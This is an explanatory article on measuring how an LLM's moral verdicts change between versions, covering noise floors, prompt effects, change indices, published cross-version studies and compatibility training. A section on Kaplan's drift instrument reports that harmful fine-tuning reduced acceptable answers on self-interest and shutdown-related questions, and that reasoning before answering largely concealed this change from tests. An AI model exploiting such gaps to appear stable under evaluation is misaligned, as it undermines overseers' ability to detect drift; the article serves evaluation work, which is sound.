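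Verdicts depend on the instructions as well as the story. On 100 unedited conflicts, asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation, changed 22.5% overall and 39% for GPT-4.1. Letting the models answer freely, without a list of verdicts, changed 55%. The sample had equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so it over-represents the less stable ones, such as "no one is at fault". But these effects are large enough that a difference in prompts between two tests could easily be mistaken for a difference between versions.

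*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) reports effects of similar size in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. In simulated conversations about 200 dilemmas, the user gave one reason for an action and one against it. Reversing the order of the reasons changed the final judgment in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Presenting them in two messages instead of one changed it in 10% to 24%. The researchers ran each model with a single random seed, which fixes the sequence of random choices, so they could not measure how often the judgment would change if the same conversation were repeated.

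Ordinary paraphrases may change verdicts less often. Madur gave five recent models ten pairs of equivalent scenarios, and every model gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine pairs. With only ten pairs, however, a model with a true inconsistency rate of 20% or more could easily score this well.

### Questions that favour "yes" or "no"

A model may also lean towards a particular answer word. Huang asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. A consistent model should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning nearly always answered "no" to both, scoring −0.91 on a scale where −1 means always answering "no" to both.

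A model's tendency to favor one answer word could produce a false finding about an update. Suppose the old version tends to answer "no" to everything and the new one does not. The new version will look more permissive if a researcher asks "Is this permissible?" and stricter if the question is "Is this wrong?" Both results would come from the old version's tendency to say "no", not from a change in moral outlook.

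Researchers can average out these effects by asking both questions with the two answer options in both orders, but some biases can remain. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed consistent on this test, but it still favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 when the answers were labelled A and B. When Huang reversed the question by rewriting the whole sentence instead of changing one verb, the bias shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, too little to distinguish from zero.

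Another option is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify it. In Huang's experiment, classifiers from two companies agreed on 99.3% of replies. They disagreed only about whether the model had made a decision, never about which action it supported. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that free answers can differ from forced ones, so the researcher should choose the format that users will meet and keep it the same for both versions.

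### Comparing versions case by case

After repeating the cases and varying the wording, the researcher can ask which verdicts the update changed. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) borrowed a method for this from clinical psychology. Therapists can use the Reliable Change Index, which Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax published in 1991, to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error would explain. Cacioli treated each exam question as a patient and the model update as the therapy.

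The experiment used 2,000 questions in physics, law, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro, and compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. All four models had 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each answered every question ten times, which gave a share of right answers between 0 and 1. The index for a question is

RCI = (new share − old share) ÷ S

where S is the expected size of random differences:

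S = √(E₁² + E₂²)

E₁ and E₂ are the measurement errors of the old and new versions. Each comes from the spread of that version's scores across questions and from its reliability, which is the degree to which two halves of the ten answers give the same scores:

E = standard deviation of the shares × √(1 − reliability)

For the Llama pair, the reliabilities were 0.973 and 0.966, the errors were 0.058 and 0.062, and S was 0.085. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so the share had to move by more than 1.96 × 0.085 = 0.167. Shares based on ten answers move in steps of 0.1, so the number of right answers had to change by at least two.

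Llama's accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points and Qwen's by 2.8. Qwen's small average gain was the net result of much larger changes in both directions, as 15.3% of questions reliably improved and 12.7% reliably got worse. The Llama figures are less dependable because the counts conflict. The full set of 2,000 questions contains 426 reliable changes, but 952 of those questions supposedly contain 591.

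Cacioli also compared the index with the usual method of asking once at temperature zero, for the Llama pair only. That method flagged 329 questions as changed, and 83 of these (25%) had not changed reliably. It missed 179 of the 425 questions that had (42%). (The study's abstract describes the 25% as a share of unchanged questions, but it is a share of the flagged changes.)

These figures probably overstate how many changes were real, because a single value of S doesn't suit every question. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong have no random variation, so they lower the average error. Variation is much larger on questions that a model gets right about half the time. If an unchanged model has a probability of 0.5 of being right, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two right answers 50% of the time. At a probability of 0.8, the figure is 39%. All of these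 differences would count as reliable changes under the index.

Keeping false alarms below 5% would require a difference of about five answers out of ten at a probability of 0.5, and four out of ten at 0.8. About 71% of the 426 Llama changes were at least four answers, so many of them were surely real. But some of the 179 "missed" changes may have been noise that the single-answer method correctly excluded. Cacioli reports that even more changes counted as reliable when the error was estimated separately by difficulty, and takes this as a sign that the index is cautious. But the calculation above suggests that the index counts changes as reliable too easily on the questions whose answers vary most. Cacioli accepts that a statistical model designed for counts of right and wrong answers would fit better.

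The index still works for moral verdicts because it doesn't need a reference answer. A researcher can replace the share of right answers with the share of "permissible" verdicts and find the cases where that share has changed. Reference answers are then needed only to decide which changes were losses. But the researcher should set a separate threshold for each case, and check the thresholds by comparing ten answers from the old version with ten more from the same version. If that comparison flags 8% of cases, flagging 10% after an update is only weak evidence that the update changed any verdicts.

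### Testing the test

Kaplan (October 2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied the same idea to the test as a whole. Laboratories check a scale by weighing one object twice and weighing objects of known weight, then state the smallest difference the scale can detect. Kaplan did the equivalent for tests of a model's disposition, its stable tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests or declining to seek more power than a task requires. Kaplan tested two small, openly available models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

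The null test compared two runs of each model. Across 40 models and settings, the share of acceptable answers on questions about self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points between runs. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance at the 5% level, so false positives were rare.

To check that his method could detect real changes, Kaplan created changes of known strength. He further trained copies of the models on answers to 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers from none to all. Each copy received the same questions and the same amount of training, so only that share differed. When Qwen answered without reasoning first, its share of acceptable answers about self-interest was 15 percentage points lower after training on 50% harmful answers than after training on correct advice alone. It was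 30 points lower at 75% and 43 points lower at 100%.

Kaplan's statistical unit is the question stem, a single question worded six ways. Thirty stems give 180 prompts, but a model whose answer accepts being switched off in one wording will probably give the same answer in the others. Treating the 180 answers as independent would make the results look more precise than they are. In Kaplan's data, the correlation between wordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

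The same applies to moral tests that include many variants of a few dilemmas. Huang collected 1.35 million answers, but most of the analysis concerns 18 dilemmas, so Huang treats those dilemmas as the sample. Collecting a million more answers about them would add little evidence about how a model judges other dilemmas.

Kaplan also reports the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). For Qwen with reasoning on, this smallest detectable change was about 3 points on self-interest. Answers from Llama and from Qwen without reasoning varied more, so it was between 6.5 and 11 points for them. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many stems. Better scoring would help much less, because the AI classifier that sorted the answers caused only 2% to 16% of the variability.

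A developer who tests 30 moral cases and reports "no significant change" may have missed a large change. Kaplan therefore gives a range for the change that could remain undetected, such as plus or minus 3 points.

Two features of the instrument don't carry over directly to moral flips. Kaplan wrote the questions so that no reasonable reviewer would dispute the acceptable answer, which is impossible for contested cases. The instrument also measures changes in an average, where flips in opposite directions can cancel out.

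Developers can adapt the null test and the known doses to count flips. They could train a copy of the old version to reverse its verdicts on one kind of case, such as broken promises, and measure what share of the reversals the test detects. They wouldn't need to know which verdicts are correct.

### Reasoning can hide a change

Kaplan found that after training at a dose of 75%, Qwen's acceptable answers about self-interest fell by 30.4 points with reasoning off, but by only 1.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero, when the same trained model reasoned before answering. A test with reasoning on would therefore have missed a considerable change, which would have appeared as soon as someone turned reasoning off to save time or money.

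A little reasoning before the answer hid most of the change. In a further experiment at the same dose, the drop was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points after 256 tokens of reasoning (tokens are short pieces of text, mostly words or parts of words). Misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable answer occurred in under 2% of replies, so concealed bad intentions do not explain the smaller drop.

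Kaplan offers several possible explanations. The harmful training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also restore the influence of the model's original safety training. And reasoning pushed every copy towards perfect scores, which leaves less room for differences, though this can't explain a gap of 30 points. At doses of 90% and above, however, the change was visible even with reasoning on.

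The experiment used one small reasoning model and deliberately harmful training, so it doesn't show how often ordinary updates hide changes in this way. It is still a strong reason to test both settings.

Madur measured what the setting does to moral verdicts when the model's parameters stay the same. Five models judged 100 scenarios three times with reasoning off or at its minimum, and three times with a light reasoning setting. Comparing the two majority verdicts gave these changes:

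| | Verdicts changed | 95% interval | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 1% | 0% to 3% | 33 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1% | 0% to 3% | 532 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 6% | 2% to 11% | 84 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1** | 8% | 3% to 14% | 912 |
| **Qwen3.5-397B** | 9% | 4% to 15% | 2,639 |

The smaller figures may be noise. When Madur ran each scenario three times with the same model and setting, the three verdicts differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. With that much variation, the majority verdicts from two sets of three runs could differ on nearly 5 scenarios by chance. The changes of 8% and 9% probably reflect a real effect, but the 1% figures do not show one.

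Claude's low figure may also mean only that it hardly reasoned. Huang similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of requests at the low-effort setting. Researchers should therefore report how much each version reasoned as well as its effort setting. Otherwise, a change in how much a model reasons could look like a change in its moral views. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1-mini on the footbridge dilemma has this problem, because the two models differ in their training as well as in how much they reason.

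### A defensible report

A report on moral flips should show the same calculation for the old version against itself and for the old version against the new one. With the assumed variation on 150 cases, the 1,000-case example gives:

| | Old version against itself | Old version against new |
|---|---|---|
| **Churn** | 4.8% | 11.0% |
| **NFR** | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| **Positive flip rate** | 2.4% | 7.0% |

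An NFR of 4.0% is much less alarming when the floor is 2.4%. The difference is 16 negative flips, and chance alone would typically move it by about 8. That is weak evidence that the update caused any negative flips, and it is weaker if the 1,000 cases are variants of 100 dilemmas. The positive flips are much further above their floor, so there is stronger evidence of improvement than of loss.

Readers would also need the following information to interpret such a table:

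- the source of the reference answers, and separate rates and noise floors for settled and contested cases, since a model may waver more on cases that divide people
- the number of independent dilemmas, the number of wordings of each, and the number of answers per wording
- the exact prompts, with both forms of any yes-or-no question, and the treatment of refusals
- the temperature, the dates of the runs, and the results with reasoning on and off
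- the cases on which the share of each verdict moved by more than the old version's own variation, with the direction of each move
- the smallest change that the test could reliably detect

Most developers can afford such a test. With 1,000 cases, three wordings and ten answers per wording, two runs of the old version and one of the new require 90,000 answers. Madur's 3,000 requests to five models cost about $30, so at the same price per request the test would cost about $900. Testing with reasoning both on and off would double the number of answers and probably more than double the cost, because reasoning produces more text.

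## What has been measured between released versions

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published negative flip rate (NFR) or backward trust compatibility (BTC) for any set of moral cases. Most studies compare released versions by their averages, such as how often each version would save pedestrians rather than passengers. These averages show that moral verdicts change between releases, sometimes drastically, but they rarely show how many changed.

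### Whom a driverless car should spare

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) is the widest comparison. It covers 52 models, and newer versions have since replaced most of them. The scenarios follow the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Each model chose between two outcomes in 5,000 to 50,000 randomly generated scenarios.

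The two groups at risk differ in features such as age, number and whether they are obeying traffic signals. For each of nine features, the researchers calculated an average marginal component effect, which measures how much that feature alone influences the choice. For obeying the law, it is

score = share of law-abiding groups spared − share of law-breaking groups spared

averaged over all the other features. A score of 1 means that the model always spares the law-abiding group, and 0 means that the law makes no difference. When one group obeys the law and the other breaks it, a score of 0.7 corresponds to sparing the law-abiding group 85% of the time (0.85 − 0.15).

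Some scores changed greatly from one version to the next:

| | Preference | Earlier version | Later version | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | law-abiding over law-breaking | 0.7 | about 0 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| **GPT-3.5** | humans over pets | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash** | pedestrians over passengers | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| **Claude Sonnet, 3 to 3.5** | pedestrians over passengers | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
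| **Claude Haiku, 3 to 3.5** | pedestrians over passengers | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

The Gemini reversal happened between releases 001 and 002 of the same model. Between versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models, one started to favour pedestrians and the other stopped. GPT-4 hardly changed between March 2023 and January 2024.

The researchers measured how close each model was to human answers by treating the nine scores as coordinates and taking the distance between the model's scores and the human averages. Updates did not consistently reduce this distance. For Claude Sonnet, it fell from 1.2 to 0.9 with version 3.5 and then rose to 1.0 with a later release. For the small Llama models, it went from 1.1 (Llama 2) to 0.8 (Llama 3) and then to 1.6 (Llama 3.1). GPT-4 came closest, at 0.6 in January 2024, but the next version was back at 0.8.

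A model's distance from the human score is a poor guide to how much the model has changed. On the choice between pedestrians and passengers, Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 0.8 below the human score to 0.6 above it. This brought it slightly closer to the human score, but the share of scenarios in which it saved the pedestrians rose from about 15% to 85%, so at least 70% of its verdicts on this choice flipped.

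The study reports only averages, so this minimum is the most that can be inferred about individual verdicts. It also used the same prompt throughout, so some of the swings may come from the way each version handles that prompt. Another wording might have produced smaller swings.

### The dispute over a utilitarian shift

Pfeffer and colleagues compared GPT-4o with o1-mini and concluded that ChatGPT's answers become "decisively more utilitarian" as its capacity grows. A utilitarian answer here accepts one death to prevent five. They used the footbridge dilemma and the original trolley dilemma, in which pulling a lever sends the trolley onto a side track where it kills one person instead of five.

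Himmelreich (2026) repeated Pfeffer and colleagues' experiment in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* Because OpenAI had retired o1-mini, the replication compared the same GPT-4o version with two newer reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. It also added GPT-4o-mini, a small model without extended reasoning that the original experiment had not tested.

With the original prompts and 1,000 requests per dilemma, the reasoning models again answered "yes" more often than GPT-4o. But these prompts name the dilemma without describing it ("You know the Trolley Problem") and then ask for advice ("Should I pull the lever?"). Himmelreich therefore tried three variants, with 100 requests each. One described the situation in full, one asked whether the act was "morally permissible", and one reversed the order of "yes" and "no". Describing the situation changed the "yes" rates as follows:

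| | Trolley, original | Trolley, described | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| **o3-mini** | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| **o3** | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

The apparent shift on the trolley dilemma comes from the prompt. With the original prompt, GPT-4o answered "no" to pulling the lever only 17% of the time, and 69% of its replies were refusals or gave no clear answer. When the prompt described the situation, GPT-4o answered "yes" every time.

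Himmelreich attributes the evasive replies to the request for advice, since asking whether pulling the lever was permissible also raised the "yes" rate to 99%. That can't be the whole explanation, because the variant with the full description still asked "Should I pull the lever?" and GPT-4o answered it directly. Asking for advice seems to have caused evasion only when the prompt named the dilemma instead of describing it.

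Part of the original claim holds for the footbridge dilemma. No wording led GPT-4o to endorse pushing the man, while o3-mini and o3 often endorsed it when the prompt described the situation. With the original prompt, however, both reasoning models answered "no" more often than "yes", and o3-mini refused 86% of the time.

GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" 92% of the time when asked whether pushing was permissible, but almost never when asked whether the user should do it. These answers can be consistent, because an act can be permissible without being advisable. But the model also answered "yes" to the trolley question after Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its answers may not reflect a moral view.

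The evidence therefore supports only the claim that some of OpenAI's reasoning models are more willing than GPT-4o to endorse pushing the man, at least under some wordings. It does not support a general utilitarian shift. Both studies measure how often each model gives each verdict on individual dilemmas, but two dilemmas are far too few for a flip rate.

The replication also found, by accident, that GPT-4o's answers changed without a change of version. On 5 March 2026, the model answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time. Nine days later, with the same version, prompt and settings, it did so 14% of the time. Pfeffer and colleagues had found 41.5% with that version. Answers were stable within each session, so random variation is an unlikely cause. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have altered a safety filter outside the model.

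Kaplan describes a similar case, in which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

### Stages of moral development

Han and Chua gave a moral psychology test, the Defining Issues Test, to two pairs of successive chatbot versions in August 2025 (*Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, 2026). The test builds on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops from self-interest, through respect for rules and conventions, to universal principles such as justice.

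The test has five stories. In one, a doctor must decide whether to give a suffering patient an overdose of painkiller. The model chooses what the character should do, then rates 12 considerations by importance and ranks the top four. The main score reflects how much weight those rankings give to considerations from Kohlberg's highest level.

The score fell from 63.0 for Claude 4 to 57.6 for Claude 4.1, but rose from 59.4 for ChatGPT 4o to 63.8 for ChatGPT 5. A second score, which also rewards a model for rejecting self-interested considerations, fell by 7.1 points for Claude and rose by 6.3 for ChatGPT. All four models were still in the test's most principled category.

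Each model took the test ten times, and the scores varied little between runs, so the differences between models are probably not random variation. But every run used the same five stories, and different stories might give a different ranking. Han and Chua suggest that more frequent alignment adjustments may have constrained Claude 4.1's reasoning, but they did not test this.

Han and Chua's test scores are averages, and they measure which reasons a model ranks highly, not which verdict it reaches. A model's reasons and verdicts can change separately. When Madur switched on reasoning in GPT-5.5, the model named a different ethical framework for its answer in 11% of scenarios but changed its verdict in only 6%. Han and Chua collected each model's choice of action, so they could have counted flips, but they report only the test scores.

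### Distance from an American baseline

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). Each description illustrates a violation of a type of moral concern from Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory. For example, a student who copies a classmate's exam answers violates fairness, and an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year violates loyalty. A US sample described as nationally representative had rated the same behaviour for a 2015 study.

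On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was widest for loyalty. For almost all developers, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings.

The evidence for that last finding is fairly weak. It comes from a plot that compresses each model's ratings into two dimensions, and Kirgis reports no statistical test of the trend. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of updates from that of model size, because it includes models of different sizes, such as Claude 3 Opus and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kirgis acknowledges that more scenarios and more human samples would strengthen the results.

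In the Moral Machine study, by contrast, larger openly available models tended to be closer to human preferences (the correlation between model size and distance from those preferences was −0.54). The two studies used different questions and human samples, so neither refutes the other. Neither is enough to conclude that more capable models generally become more or less human in their moral judgments. Because people disagree with one another, moving away from their average is not necessarily a mistake.

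Kirgis reports average differences but not flips, although the experiment produced a rating for every description. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) likewise reports how often GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 put one moral foundation ahead of others.

Unlike studies that found large differences, *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) found mostly stable moral profiles in models on six platforms. A model's profile can stay stable even if many of its individual verdicts flip.

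Naser (2026), in *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications*, tracked moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan points out that neither this study nor the similar ones alongside it reports the smallest change its method could detect.

### Truthfulness, bias and safety scores

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), an audit of openly available models, gives a better idea of how far scores can move between generations. It tested three successive generations from each of four model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks of 200 questions each, with three wordings of the prompt.

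Benchmark scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next. To estimate how much scores would change by chance, the researchers simulated generations with the same underlying accuracy and found an average change of 2.2 points. Of the 40 changes they measured, 47.5% were decreases. The largest was on a test of common misconceptions, where Qwen2 scored 51.3% and Qwen2.5 scored 24.7%.

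These benchmarks cover truthfulness, social bias and safety, but none tests moral verdicts. A model may get better at avoiding stereotypes without changing its verdicts on broken promises. The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and the researchers had modified four of the five benchmarks. Their simulation did not account for every generation answering the same questions, so they present the comparison with chance as a rough guide, not a significance test.

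The audit can't be used to calculate a flip rate either, because Fan and colleagues saved only the number of right answers on each test, not which questions each model got right. They have since changed their software to save every answer.

### Opinions counted one at a time

The closest thing to a flip count on value-laden questions is several years old. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls, such as whether the United States will become less important in the world.

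The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 both answered nearly all the opinion questions, but 27% of their answers differed. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice, and answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. The 27% difference between versions is about four times the larger of these rates, which is strong evidence that the update itself changed many answers.

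GPT-4 changed mainly in how often it answered. It answered 97.6% of the questions in March but only 22.1% in June, because it had begun to reply that as an AI it had no personal opinions. A comparison of only the questions that both versions answered would miss this change.

The poll questions have no correct answers, so the 27% is churn and not an NFR, and few of the questions resemble moral cases. The figure is also weak evidence about current models. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In these models, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened considerably.

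### Why averages cannot supply the rate

A study that reports only the accuracy of each version fixes the NFR within limits that are often too wide to be useful:

lowest possible NFR = old accuracy − new accuracy, or zero if the new version is more accurate

highest possible NFR = old accuracy or new error rate, whichever is smaller

In the 1,000-case example, accuracy rose from 82% to 85%. The old version could have been right on all, some or none of the 15% of cases that the new one got wrong, so the NFR could be anything from 0% to 15%, and BTC anything from 82% to 100%.

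The limits on NFR are much wider for less accurate models. In Fan and colleagues' audit, Mistral scored 50.8% on common misconceptions before its first update and 51.2% after it, so its NFR could have been anywhere from 0% to 48.8%. A large fall in accuracy is more informative. Qwen's score on the same test fell by 26.6 points, so its NFR was at least 26.6%.

Average moral preferences have the same weakness. GPT-4's score for saving women over men stayed at about 0.4, which corresponds to saving the women in 70% of such scenarios. Two versions with that score might agree on every scenario or disagree on as many as 60% of them. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto describe GPT-4's judgments as consistent across versions, but their scores can show consistency only in its overall preferences.

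If a study also reports churn, the gap can close completely. With two possible verdicts,

NFR = (churn − gain in accuracy) ÷ 2

which gives (11.0% − 3.0%) ÷ 2 = 4.0% in the 1,000-case example. With more than two possible answers, some changes may replace one wrong answer with another, so the formula gives only an upper limit. Chen and colleagues' results on a US medical licensing exam show how much this narrows the range. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed, so its NFR was between 4.2% and 8.2%. GPT-3.5 lost only 0.8 points of accuracy but changed 27.9% of its answers, which puts its NFR somewhere between 0.8% and about 14%.

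Researchers already make such counts case by case on other tasks, as Sheng and Lu did with mathematics and multiple-choice questions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) counts the regressions when a newer model replaces an older one in judging whether a document is relevant to a search. In nearly all the model families it covers, a prompt with a detailed rubric led to more regressions than a prompt without one. Relevance, like morality, is partly a matter of opinion, so the method could also be used on moral cases.

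### Datasets that could fill the gap

Several public datasets would allow a researcher to calculate a flip rate for moral verdicts, some of them without running any model:

| | Cases | Possible reference answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral Machine data from bin Ahmad and Takemoto** | 5,000 to 50,000 accident scenarios per model | average human preferences | no human verdict on each scenario |
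| **Poll answers from Chen and colleagues** | 1,506 questions | poll results | few moral questions, and only versions from 2023 |
| **Descriptions used by Kirgis** | 116 | average US ratings | too few cases |
| **MoralChoice** | about 1,360 scenarios | the obvious answer to the clear-cut scenarios | no obvious answer to the ambiguous half |
| **Moral Dilemma Dataset** | 1,618 personal conflicts | about 32 judgments on each | judgments from a single online forum |

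The Moral Machine data would be the quickest to use because the models' answers are already public. A researcher could calculate churn directly after checking that both versions received the same scenarios. An NFR would be more doubtful because it requires a correct answer for each scenario. Even the strong human preference for saving people over pets, at about 0.6, corresponds to only an 80 to 20 split, and many scenarios set one preference against another.

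A researcher could turn ratings of the descriptions that Kirgis used into verdicts by counting a rating of 2 ("somewhat wrong") or higher as "wrong". But a negative flip rate of 4% would then amount to about five flips, so a single unstable answer could change the rate noticeably.

MoralChoice is probably the best starting point for a new test because it separates clear-cut scenarios from ambiguous ones. The Decoder's *ChatGPT, Claude & Co share moral values* describes the original study, which put the scenarios to 28 models. In one clear-cut scenario, a driver approaching a pedestrian can brake or accelerate. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses 587 clear-cut and 680 ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice to check whether a model keeps its verdict when the two options are swapped. Running the same scenarios on two versions of a model would give a negative flip rate for the clear-cut cases,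 where a negative flip is almost certainly a mistake, and a churn rate for the ambiguous ones.

The Moral Dilemma Dataset has enough human judgments to calculate the majority, weighted and set-based rates for the same update, but its mix of cases would strongly affect the results. Using conflicts from the same forum, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that rewording a story changed 54% of the verdicts that no one was at fault, but only 9% of those that blamed the other person, which made up more than half of the total. If updates affect verdicts the way rewording does, the overall rate would look reassuringly low even though verdicts on the harder conflicts changed often, so researchers should report a separate rate for each kind of verdict.

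The noise floor may also differ between the two versions. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that within a model family, newer and larger models tend to be almost evenly divided on fewer cases. A floor measured only on the old version could therefore be too high for the new one, so running both versions twice would be safer.

Old versions do not stay available indefinitely. Less than two years after o1-mini's release, Himmelreich could no longer test it, and nobody outside OpenAI can now collect its verdicts on new cases. Outside researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the parameters of openly available models. For commercial models, they would need to collect the old version's verdicts before the developer withdraws it.

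## How compatibility training works

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a case. The training process adjusts the parameters to make the average loss smaller. For verdicts, the usual choice is

ordinary loss = −log(probability the model gives to the reference answer)

With natural logarithms, a model that gives the reference answer a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11. The loss is 0.69 at 50% and 2.30 at 10%. Compatibility training adds a second term to this formula, and only that term depends on the old version.

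### An extra penalty for new errors

The simplest method comes from Bansal and colleagues, who call their added term "dissonance":

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

Dissonance equals the ordinary loss on cases that the old version got right, and zero on all other cases. The developer chooses λ, the weight on dissonance. If λ is 1, a mistake on a case that the old version got right adds twice as much to the total loss as the same mistake elsewhere. The developer needs nothing from the old version except its verdict on each training case, and checks that verdict against a reference answer.

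Bansal and colleagues also tried two variants that use the old version's probabilities. One of these, imitation, penalises the new version on every case for departing from those probabilities. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. The imitation term needs no reference answers, but it copies the old version's mistakes. If the old version gave "wrong" a probability of 70% on a case where the reference answer is "permissible", imitation pulls the new version towards the same probability.

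Strict imitation avoids copying the old version's mistakes by applying the penalty only where the old version was right. But it still copies the old version's confidence. If the old version gave the right verdict a probability of 60%, strict imitation penalises a new version that gives it 95%.

The researchers compared all three penalties on predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The plain penalty on new errors gave the best combination of accuracy and compatibility on every task. Both imitation penalties did worse because the old model, trained on only 200 examples, was less accurate and its probabilities were unreliable. With each penalty, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but high compatibility could lower it a lot.

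### Positive-congruent training

Yan and colleagues wanted to reduce errors and negative flips together, which they call positive-congruent training. Their general formula is

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × filter × distance

The distance measures how far the new model's output is from a target, usually the old model's output. The filter weights that distance for each training example. λ is set to 1.

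The simplest version of Yan and colleagues' method gives extra weight to images that the old model labelled correctly. It uses the same formula as Bansal and colleagues' dissonance, but it worked poorly in Yan and colleagues' tests. Retraining the same network design on ImageNet gave a negative flip rate (NFR) of 6.44%, and the extra weight reduced it only to 5.72%. On iNaturalist, a collection of animal and plant photographs, the extra weight raised the NFR from 7.77% to 11.07%. Yan and colleagues found it hard to choose a λ large enough to have an effect without making the network memorise its training images. Bansal and colleagues' main results came from a much simpler model, which was probably less able to memorise.

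Focal distillation worked far better. It uses the old model's output as the target and this filter:

filter = α + β if the old model was right, and α if it was wrong

The base weight α pulls the new model towards the old one on every example, and the focal weight β strengthens that pull on examples the old model got right. The method therefore needs the old model's full output on each example and a label to check whether the old model was right.

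The researchers tried two ways of measuring the distance between the two models' outputs. The first, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. It worked only after the researchers had heavily flattened both models' probabilities. The second, logit matching, takes half the sum of the squared differences between the raw scores that the models compute before turning them into probabilities. It did slightly better.

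Focal distillation, using logit matching with α = 1 and β = 5, cut the negative flip rate on ImageNet from 6.44% to 2.35%. The new model's error rate rose only slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Since the old model's error rate was 30.24%, the positive flip rate must also have fallen, from about 6.4% to 2.1%.

Changing the two weights gave these results:

| α (pull on every image) | β (extra pull where the old model was right) | Error rate | NFR |
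|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| 0 | 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| 1 | 0 | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| 1 | 1 | 30.59% | 2.75% |
| 1 | 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| 1 | 10 | 30.44% | 2.39% |
| 1 | 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% |

Training the new model to follow the old one only where the old one was right (α = 0) reduced negative flips less than ordinary distillation (β = 0), which follows the old model everywhere. Yan and colleagues conclude that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images, including those the old model got wrong. Their comparison is incomplete because they report no result with α at zero and β above 1. Giving more weight to the old model's right answers alone might have worked better.

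Focal distillation reduces the new model's accuracy more when that model is much better than the old one. In one test, the old model was a small network trained on half of the data, and the new one was a larger network trained on all of it. Focal distillation lowered the negative flip rate from 3.56% to 2.44%, but it raised the new model's error rate from 23.8% to 27.9%.

### When the new version has more possible answers

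Focal distillation also helped less when the new model had to learn additional categories. When Yan and colleagues increased the number of image categories from 500 to 1,000, focal distillation with logit matching reduced the NFR only from 8.05% to 7.37%. The same problem could arise with moral verdicts if a developer adds "it depends" to a model that could previously answer only "permissible" or "wrong".

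*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for updates that add new categories. A margin is the gap between a model's score for the right category and its highest score for any other. New categories tend to shrink the margins of the old ones, so small changes in the scores are more likely to flip an answer.

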